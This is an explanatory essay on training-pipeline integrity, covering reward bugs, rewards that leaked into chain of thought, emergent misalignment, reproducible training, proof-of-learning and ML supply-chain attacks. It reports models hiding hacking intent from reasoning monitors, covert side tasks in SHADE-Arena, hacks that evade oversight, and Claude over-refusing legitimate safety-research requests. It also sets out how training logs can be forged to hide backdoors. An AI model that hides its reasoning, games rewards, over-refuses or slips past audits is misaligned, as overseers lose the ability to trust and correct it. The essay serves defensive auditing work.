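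In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions. The instruction changed only the serving configuration, so the habit that the training configuration had produced remained in the weights.

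OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so its explanation rests on correlations, though several of them agree. Mentions of goblins are also easy to detect, because anyone can count a rare word. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could make that overconfidence spread in the same way, and counting a single word would not reveal it.

### Rewards that reached the model's reasoning

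Developers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. This works best if training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* showed that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and teaches the model to hide its intent. Companies therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the reward code. Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) clarifying that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

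Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

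Anthropic does not know how much the training error changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the steps down. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model must carry out a side task without giving itself away, the success rate on long transcripts rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed, but so may a general gain in ability, and nobody can separate the two without a version of the model trained with the error fixed.

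*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, points out that a separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models. A model that doesn't sharply separate thinking from answering may apply what it learns from rewards on its answers to its reasoning, even if the reward code never sees the reasoning.

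Old settings can also affect models trained in later runs. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Similarly, the number 11 in Thompson's compiler passed from version to version long after it had disappeared from the source.

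Google had something that Anthropic lacked, a second run to compare. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Over the course of training:

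- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the reward code had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The increase in hacking may have had other causes, and one pair of small runs is not enough to tell how large the effect would be in a production model.

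### Finding a fault that raises no error

None of these incidents caused a crash. Training software handles a reward as a number and a chain of thought as text, so it runs normally even when it scores the wrong text or rewards mentions of goblins slightly too much. Bad settings can also cause serious failures in conventional software. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again. But Knight's loss was obvious within the hour, whereas OpenAI took months to trace the cause of the goblin mentions.

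Ordinary engineering could prevent some of these faults. Sculley and colleagues warn against passing information as plain numbers without labelling what they mean. The same advice applies to text. If developers gave written reasoning its own data type, a program that passed it to the reward code would stop with an error. This wouldn't have helped with the goblins, because the Nerdy reward received the right text and scored it wrongly.

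Another check is to read the inputs the reward code receives. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random samples would probably have exposed the error in Mythos Preview. The chance that n random samples all miss a fault affecting a fraction p of episodes is (1 − p)^n, which supports this suggestion. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 samples miss all of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000, though finding rarer faults would require reading far more samples.

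| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Whoever reads the samples must also know that the reasoning should be absent, or they may see it in every sample and think nothing of it. Sampling at random is also inefficient, because these faults tend to cluster. A fault in the code for one kind of task will often affect most episodes of that task, so a few samples from every kind of task could reveal it even if that task makes up a tiny part of the run. Redwood adds that auditors could concentrate on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that one person would need a couple of weeks to build a process that catches most such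 faults before training.

Redwood Research also describes a test that a computer can run without anyone reading the samples:

1. Take a random episode and score it several times, to see how much the reward varies by itself.
2. Change the written reasoning and leave everything else in the episode as it was.
3. Score the episode again. If the reward moves by more than its usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the reward code.

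Running this on 30,000 episodes is practical, so the test could find even the 0.01% fault. However, the change has to be one that would affect the reward. With a penalty like Google's, rewording a remark about file names might not change the reward, but inserting "I will cheat on this test" probably would. Developers could test for the word "goblin" in a similar way, by replacing "little goblin" with "little bug" in an answer and scoring it again, but only once they suspected the word.

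Anthropic already had other checks. Before training, it examines its tasks for rewards that a model could exploit or that don't match the instructions. Anthropic says that this process caught many problems but missed some, and that it has not measured how well the process works. It also monitors episodes during training. When it tested a key component of that monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, the component flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch a hack in which a wrong answer was stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it. These checks look mainly for bad behaviour and for flaws that encourage it, and a reward function that has access to the wrong text does not necessarily produce either.

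### Narrow training with broad effects

Even a developer who knows exactly what is in the training data may not foresee what the model will learn from it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper that builds on the experiment, reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

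The control conditions help to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not produce it either, so flaws in the code are not enough. The context seems to be the deciding factor. Plausibly, a model that learns to give people unsafe code they have not asked for also learns something general about what kind of assistant it is. The role of context makes training data harder to review, because a filter that examined only the code could not tell the harmful dataset from the educational one.

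Reward hacking learned in training can spread in a similar way. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking did serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacking that required the model to evade oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so some of the increase may come from familiarity with the format. Anthropic had found broader misalignment in models that learned to hack tasks from its own production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up from AISI by Golechha, Black and Bloom, found some of the same effect outside a company's production system.

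Anthropic uses a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, which resembles the educational framing in the insecure-code experiment. The training prompt describes the hack as permissible, so that a model that hacks is less likely to learn that it is the sort of model that breaks rules. However, in Anthropic's test of its monitoring, one hack went undetected because an inoculation prompt had described it as allowed.

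A careless choice of training data does not always produce a malicious model. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, and reports that small changes to its production training do not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. It puts limited weight on this finding because the models in that research were much less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring also reliably detected every dataset the company tried from earlier papers on emergent misalignment.

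Monitoring of that kind works when individual examples look wrong, but they don't always. At one point Claude began to refuse too many legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between sets of training examples about safe behaviour in autonomous tasks. The imbalance had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. The company corrected it without adding any examples about safety research. Someone checking the original training examples one at a time could have approved them all, because the fault was in their proportions.

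## Why a training run is hard to repeat, and how it can be checked

A developer may publish its training data, scripts and settings, but an outsider still needs evidence that these produced the published weights. Reproducible builds provide that evidence for ordinary software, because an outsider can rebuild the program and compare hashes. A model would usually fail this comparison even if its developer were honest. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible" and describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint. A clean rerun gives a different hash, but it would have done so without the attack too, so the mismatch is not evidence of an attack.

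They are right about most models in use today, but "inherently" is too strong, because several groups have now repeated training runs bit for bit, some on different makes of chip.

### Sums that depend on their order

Much of the variation comes from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in training, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 gives 10^8 again. The order of a sum therefore matters:

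(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Models do most of their arithmetic in matrix multiplications, where each output is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits such a sum into parts, works on them in parallel and then combines the partial results. The rounding differences are normally far smaller than in this example, but one changed digit is enough to change a hash. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), two papers on repeatable training, describe what can alter the result:

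- The number of GPUs sharing the work, since each of them computes its own partial sums.
- The batch size, meaning how many examples or requests a GPU handles together, which affects how it divides its sums.
- The choice of kernel, which here means a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Software often times several kernels and uses the fastest, and they may add in different orders.
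- Timing. Some kernels add each partial result to a running total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.
- The type of chip.

Different chips can give different results even when they add numbers in the same order. When calculating a × b + c, some round only once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. With three significant decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero, and their random number generators produce different sequences from the same seed.

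### Eighty answers to one question

These effects are easiest to see when running a finished model (inference). Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 identical runs of a language model produced 80 different outputs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In these runs the software always took the most probable token, which should have produced the same output every time.

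Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies the main cause of this nondeterminism (variation between runs with the same inputs and settings) as the fact that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison 2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, whether or not the server uses GPUs. The paper also shows that the usual explanation, that parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

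A change in the last digit alters the answer only when two tokens are almost equally probable. The rest of the answer then depends on which token the model produced, so the two answers can differ greatly.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to split their sums the same way at every batch size, and all 1,000 runs then matched. This method makes inference take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long in Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of methods. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%.

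A model run in a "deterministic" setting may still give different answers to the same question. Rhyner and colleagues put 32 general-knowledge questions to an 8-billion-parameter model in a deterministic mode, and repeating a question on its own always gave the same answer. When they sent the questions in groups of four, 3 of the 32 answers changed, and when they also spread the model over four GPUs, 7 changed. The effect can be large enough to distort an evaluation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which changes in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation together shifted one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A three-point gap between two models may therefore come from differences in how they were run.

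Training by reinforcement learning also involves inference. One program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights, and the two often use different kernels and numbers of GPUs. As a result, they compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, so the updates use probabilities that don't quite match those used to generate the answers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a fix that makes both programs add numbers in the same order, however many GPUs share the model.

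### How a last-digit difference grows

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference between two runs can shrink or grow. In the single-weight model, the learning rate determines which happens. Training on the first example (input 2, correct output 3) at a learning rate of 0.05 turns a weight w into 0.6w + 0.6, so the gap between two runs shrinks by 40% at every step. At a learning rate of 0.3, the new weight is 3.6 − 1.4w, so the gap grows by 40% at every step. In a network with billions of weights, gaps can grow in some combinations of weights while they shrink in others. Growth of 1% per step would turn a difference of one part in ten million into 0.2% after 1,000 steps.

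Rhyner and colleagues measured the drift in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it twice for 200 steps, once on an AMD chip and once on an NVIDIA chip, using each manufacturer's own software for 4-bit arithmetic. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. The two runs' prediction errors differed from the first step onward. The median gap was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on source code, and at single steps it reached 13% and 20%. Coarse 4-bit numbers make the problem worse. When the researchers took the model as it was before this training and moved it from two GPUs to four, 18 times as many of its next-token predictions changed in the 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit format.

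Repeating a training run reproduces a model's average performance much more closely than its individual weights. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes rebuilding an open model from the Allen Institute for AI on Google's own chips and with different software. The copy matched the original on data that neither model had trained on. This is good evidence that the published recipe produces a model of that quality, but weak evidence that the published weights contain nothing else, because a backdoor that responds to one rare trigger would hardly affect average performance.

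Nondeterminism also makes the training software harder to test. Engineers test a new kernel by comparing its output with a trusted kernel's. The two add numbers in different orders, so the test has to accept small differences. Rhyner and colleagues warn that many incorrect kernels can pass such a test.

### What repeatable training costs

Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware.

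Determinism is already fairly common. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard practice in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. Cesarano and Monperrus's statement that two runs on the same infrastructure produce different weights is therefore no longer true in general. Estimates of how much determinism slows training vary. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training library, whereas *DASH* found that making attention, one important operation, deterministic can reduce its throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the slowest part of that operation up to 1.28 times as fast.

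The data must also arrive in the same order. Many data loaders distribute examples differently when the number of GPUs changes, for instance after a machine fails. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a tool that keeps the contents of each batch the same despite such changes.

Reproducibility across chip types has been much more demanding. The company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens over about four weeks, using 48 GPUs. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip and always rounds after multiplying and again after adding. It replaces numbers very close to zero with zero, because Apple's chips do so. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on the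 number of machines.

Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and check whether the result matches bit for bit. Each step covers 4.7 million tokens, which would take one of the original run's GPUs about 22 minutes at the speed of that run. Replaying all of the roughly 85,000 steps would take that GPU more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the audit.

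Training this way took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as with standard software. Partly for that reason, OPEN-1B trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores worse. The audit also relies on RepOps, a library that Gensyn calls proprietary. Every auditor who uses it will repeat any error in it, just as everyone who used Thompson's compiler got the same backdoor. A second, independently written library would make a match much more convincing.

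CertiSum reaches the same goal by making sums exact, so that their order can't matter. It uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which each number is a small value such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with a block of 31 others. The products of such numbers are whole multiples of a common unit. In 32-bit arithmetic, a chip can add whole numbers without any rounding as long as the total stays below 2^24, or about 16.8 million. (The 10^8 in the earlier example was above this limit.) For two lists of whole numbers, a and b, there is a cheap way to check that the sum of their products stays below it:

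|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … ≤ (|a₁| + |a₂| + …) × (largest |b|)

If the right-hand side is below 2^24, no partial sum can be rounded, whatever order the numbers are added in. CertiSum needs only the total size and largest member of each list, and can reuse them for thousands of sums. If this check fails, it tries tighter ones, and if those fail too, it recalculates the sum exactly by a slower method. For some operations that rarely pass the checks, it uses the slower method from the start. On web text, 99.2% of the outputs of matrix multiplications would fit within the limit.

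With CertiSum, 200-step training runs on AMD and NVIDIA chips produced final weights identical in every bit. A run that switched between one, two and four GPUs also matched one that stayed on a single GPU. Each step took 12% to 61% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77% longer for smaller ones. Bit-exact training across manufacturers therefore no longer has to take several times as long. But these runs were short and used at most four GPUs, so nobody yet knows whether the match would hold over months of training on thousands of chips.

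Most outsiders still couldn't use it to rebuild a leading model. They would need the developer's data, which companies rarely publish, and about as much computing power as the original run used.

### Checking a sample of the run

A verifier can avoid most of that expense by repeating only parts of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, set out the basic procedure:

1. During training, the developer keeps a log. It contains regular checkpoints, a list of the examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and the settings.
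2. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the training with the logged examples and settings.
3. The verifier accepts the interval if the result lands close enough to the next checkpoint in the log.

As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition formally, an update rule g that starts from checkpoint θᵢ and uses examples xᵢ must satisfy

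distance(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε allows for honest rounding differences. It also gives a forger room to work.

Suppose a thief has stolen a finished model with a single weight of 1.5 and wants to claim to have trained it from a starting weight of 0.5. The verifier's tolerance is 0.01. The thief writes a log of 200 steps in which the weight rises by 0.005 each time, and gives the learning rate as 0.00001. When the verifier repeats the first step, the gradient of −8 moves the weight by only 0.00008, to 0.50008. This differs from the logged value of 0.505 by less than 0.01, so the verifier accepts the step. It accepts every other step for the same reason, even though the thief has done no training.

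An insider can exploit the tolerance more subtly, by following the logged training procedure but adding a change smaller than ε at each step. Ordinary rounding errors point in roughly random directions and largely cancel, so after 10,000 steps they typically add up to about 100 times the size of one error. Changes that point the same way could add up to 10,000 times the size of one change, if later training didn't undo them. That might be enough to install a behaviour that can't be explained from the log.

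Forging a training log is harder for a real network than for this toy example, but researchers soon managed it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of the papers on such attacks. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026) that a forger can produce an acceptable log with less computation than honest training requires.

### Leaving less room for forgery

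Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, a way to look for evidence that the model learned from the logged examples. The developer must commit in advance to a random seed, so a forger can't choose convenient starting weights or data order. A model also briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the verifier checks for this effect, which each checkpoint should show on the examples logged just before it. The method caught all the forgeries of proof-of-learning known at the time. Donaghy and colleagues object that checks of this kind give only probabilistic evidence and could miss a backdoor, which an attacker can add with very few examples.

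Another approach removes the need for a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round. Two types of GPU may get 2.4999 and 2.5001 for the same quantity, which round to 2 and 3. This happens only when a value is very close to a rounding boundary, so the developer records which way it rounded in those cases and the auditor copies the decision. The researchers repeated training exactly across GPU types for models as large as GPT-2, with a little over 100 million parameters. The method makes arithmetic slower and produces a large file of rounding decisions.

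If a training run can be repeated exactly, a referee can settle a dispute about its result with little computation. In refereed delegation, which Arun and colleagues (2025) applied to machine learning in a system called Verde, two or more parties run the same training job and publish hashes of their progress. If the final hashes differ, the referee compares the hashes from the halfway point to find out whether the disagreement arose in the first or second half. Halving the search range this way 17 times is enough to find the first step on which the parties disagree in a run of 85,000 steps. The referee then narrows the search to a single operation within that step and recalculates only that.

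The result is reliable only if at least one party is honest, and someone has to pay for every run. Rhyner and colleagues add that Verde assumes all chips round the same way, which is false for low-precision formats, and that it does not cover sums split across several GPUs.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

All these methods require the developer to show somebody its checkpoints and data, which few companies want to do. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a short file that lets a verifier check that a stated computation was done correctly without seeing the secret inputs. The developer first publishes commitments, hashes that fix the data and starting weights without disclosing them. It then translates each training step into a large system of equations that has a solution only if the developer did the step correctly, and proves that it knows a solution. The equations use exact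 whole-number arithmetic, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

Producing the proof is slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using a batch of 16 pictures. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving 85,000 steps would take about two and a half years, and OPEN-1B has 160 times as many parameters as the classifier.

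Fine-tuning can take less computation to prove, because developers often freeze a language model's weights and train a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step for this kind of fine-tuning, a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, and verification in under 0.2 seconds. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would then take five to nine hours. These times are so much shorter than Kaizen's that they need confirmation from another group. The proof method also approximates some of the model's functions, which makes the fine-tuned model slightly worse at predicting text. Nobody has come close to proving the pretraining of a large model in this way.

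### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues returned to the cheaper idea of re-running segments. SciCheck, from November 2026, is meant for scientists who want to verify each other's models:

1. The scientist who will train the model posts a blueprint to a tamper-evident ledger. It specifies the data, the network's design, the settings and the procedure for one run.
2. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model under the same blueprint and records statistics about the gradients at each step.
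3. The first scientist carries out the run and records the same statistics. After every pass through the data, the scientist posts one hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass, and can't change them afterwards without detection.
4. The verifier compares the two sets of statistics, then draws ten segments of 50 steps at random and re-runs them.

SciCheck measures the error of a re-run segment relative to how far the weights moved:

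error = distance(re-run end, logged end) / distance(re-run end, start)

This check catches the thief who stole the single-weight model. The re-run moves the weight by 0.00008 and misses the logged value by 0.00492. The error is therefore about 60 times the movement, while the loosest tolerance in the experiments was 0.84.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each. They simulated cheating by reversing the sign of part of the gradient, by corrupting training examples, or by skipping the end of the training and filling in the record with copied statistics and an unchanging checkpoint. In the main experiment of 1,620 runs, SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted examples. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the image classifier, whose GPU calculations didn't repeat exactly, and none for the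 other two kinds of network.

Skipped training was harder to catch. By the same formula as for clean tests, k random segments all miss a faked share s of the run with a probability of at most (1 − s)^k. The measurements roughly agree:

| Share of the run faked | Upper limit on faked runs that pass, by the formula (k = 10) | Faked runs that passed the re-run check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
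| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% figure is for the image classifier, and it is higher than the formula predicts mostly because of unlucky random sampling. Re-running 29 segments instead of 10 would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training was faked.

The statistical comparison contributed little. Its most useful measure is the share of the gradient that points in a consistent direction. Reversing a fraction s of the signs multiplies this share by (1 − 2s)². Reversing 30% of them leaves 16% of the original value, which is easy to notice, but reversing 10% leaves 64%, and the measure caught few of those runs. None of the statistical detectors tested flagged statistics copied from genuine training. Yet the comparison requires the most computing, because the verifier has to train a complete reference model. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing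 as one retraining, while re-running the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds. A verifier could probably rely on re-runs alone, but would still need some genuine training to set the tolerance.

Random sampling is a poor defence against someone who tampers with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor. In these experiments, the chance of drawing that segment was between 1.5% and 12%. In a run of 85,000 steps, a random sample of ten 50-step segments would include it about 0.6% of the time. Bit-exact training would let the verifier set the tolerance to zero, so any altered segment would fail when re-run. To be certain of finding a single altered segment, however, someone would have to re-run them all, as Gensyn's volunteers would.

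SciCheck also has gaps that its designers acknowledge. They did not test it against forgers who build their logs specifically to pass re-running. The protocol as described doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could log one run and submit the result of another. Checking that each segment starts where the previous one ended would fix this.

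### A perfect replay of a bad run

SciCheck verifies that a training run followed its blueprint, and even a complete, bit-exact repetition would show only that. The repetition would reproduce any flaw in the blueprint and still pass the check. If an auditor replayed OpenAI's training for GPT-5.4, every hash would match, but the reward for the Nerdy personality would favour goblins again. A replay of Google's training would again apply the accidental penalty to the same written reasoning.

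A replay would also repeat any faults in the data exactly. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit does not remove biases from a model but does identify exactly which data could have caused them. The audit can expose a backdoor that came from undisclosed examples, because a replay without those examples gives different weights. If an attacker hid the examples in the published data before training, the replay will use them too and the weights will match. The auditor then has to find them among OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 2,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

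## The operating systems, libraries and tools used for training

Training needs an operating system, many libraries, and tools to start and record the run. The developer's staff wrote only part of this code, and any of it could change the model without leaving a visible trace in the finished file. An auditor who replays the training run with the same software also repeats anything hidden in that software.

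### What each layer can reach

The table starts with the software closest to the hardware.

| Software | Job in a training run | What it can read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) | Manages memory, files and running programs | Data and checkpoints on disk, and everything in main memory |
| GPU driver | Loads programs and numbers onto the GPU | Weights, gradients and results on the GPU |
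| Container image | Packages the libraries a program needs, so that it runs the same way on every machine | Which version of each library runs |
| Communication library | Combines the gradients from many GPUs | Gradients, and weights sent between machines |
| Compiler | Translates the model's operations into GPU kernels | Any calculation, including the loss (the number that measures the model's error) |
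| Training framework, such as PyTorch | Runs the model, calculates gradients and updates the weights | Data, labels, loss, gradients, weights and checkpoints |
| Data loader | Reads, shuffles and groups the examples | Data, labels, and their order and mix |
| Scheduler | Decides which programs run on which machines | The settings and the starting checkpoint, and often passwords |
| Experiment tracker | Records settings and results | The evidence people use to choose a checkpoint |

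The single-weight model shows how these layers can affect the result. Suppose two GPUs share the training and each handles one example. At a weight of 0.5, the first GPU calculates a gradient of −8 and the second a gradient of −1. The communication library averages them to −4.5, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight becomes 0.725. If the library dropped the second gradient, the weight would become 0.9. If the data loader changed the first example's correct output from 3 to 1 in memory, the first gradient would be zero and the weight would become 0.525, even though the data file on disk would still match its published hash. Both incorrect weights are ordinary numbers, so neither raises an error.

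The table lists what each layer normally does, but the boundaries between libraries are weak. Most training programs use Python, and a library loaded into a Python program can usually read or replace other parts of it. Even a package meant only to draw progress bars could alter the loss. The operating system does keep separate programs apart, so developers can limit the damage by, for example, running data preparation as a separate program with few permissions.

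*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data and that flaws in a framework could stop the weights from updating properly. These are general warnings, not experimental results. The paper also recommends keeping a tamper-evident record of the data mix, such as 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. This record would make changes to the intended proportions detectable, but the data loader determines which examples the model receives, so checking the actual mix would require counting the examples the loader delivers from each source.

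An attacker can also change the evidence about a model instead of the model itself. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if nobody can repeat a training run exactly, the experiment tracker's record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

### How 48 projects become 392 million lines

Cesarano and Monperrus also measured how much software an AI system depends on. They listed the jobs such a system needs done, had a language model suggest open-source projects for each, and kept those whose production use they could confirm from a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog. This gave them 48 projects, each fixed at one released version.

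The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including indirect dependencies, they rely on 11,508 packages, which add another 309 million lines, or nearly four for every line in the projects an operator chose. The total is about 392 million lines, not counting comments, blank lines, and generated or bundled files.

This is an estimate for a typical system, and any given company may not run this exact collection. It covers data collection and the serving of finished models as well as training, so a single training run would use less. But the dependency count leaves out GPU drivers that load while a program runs. For projects in C and C++, it includes the packages they name but not the packages those need. It also leaves out a developer's private code.

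Shared infrastructure, such as the tools that package, deploy and monitor software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the chosen projects, and for most of the indirect dependencies. These large general-purpose systems do much more than AI needs, and every stage uses them. When NVIDIA patches one of its shared container images, for example, the update reaches both the training jobs and the deployed models built on it. A container image can also combine several others, so no single list shows everything inside it.

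The number of packages matters because an attacker needs to compromise only one. Suppose each of the 11,508 had a one in 100,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one such release would be 1 − 0.99999^11,508, or about 11%. Conventional software has the same problem, but its developers can usually replace the bad package and rebuild, whereas a trained model may keep the effects after the package is removed.

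### What intruders have taken

Attackers have already reached AI developers' machines by several routes. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux with the standard Python installer also got a malicious package. The test version needed a package called torchtriton, which the project distributed from its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, and the installer installed the PyPI version instead.

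According to PyTorch, the fake package collected keys for logging in to other machines, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It sent them to an outside server. The malicious code ran only if a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable releases were unaffected. The creator later denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, according to the security company Wiz (2022).

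The fake package imitated Triton, a compiler for GPU kernels. Its uploader could therefore have changed the calculations of any model trained with it, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler could change the programs it compiled. PyTorch reported only that the package copied files.

Model files can carry malicious code too. Some use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from early 2024, reports roughly 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. One of them gave a remote computer control of any machine that loaded it. JFrog put fake passwords on a decoy machine and connected it to the attacker's server, but the machine received no commands before the connection closed a day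 later.

The figure of 100 probably overstates the danger. JFrog says it counted only models with harmful contents, but it also says most "malicious" code on the site came from researchers testing what was possible. HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), a repost from the news site Ars Technica, likewise describes most of the flagged models as apparently harmless demonstrations.

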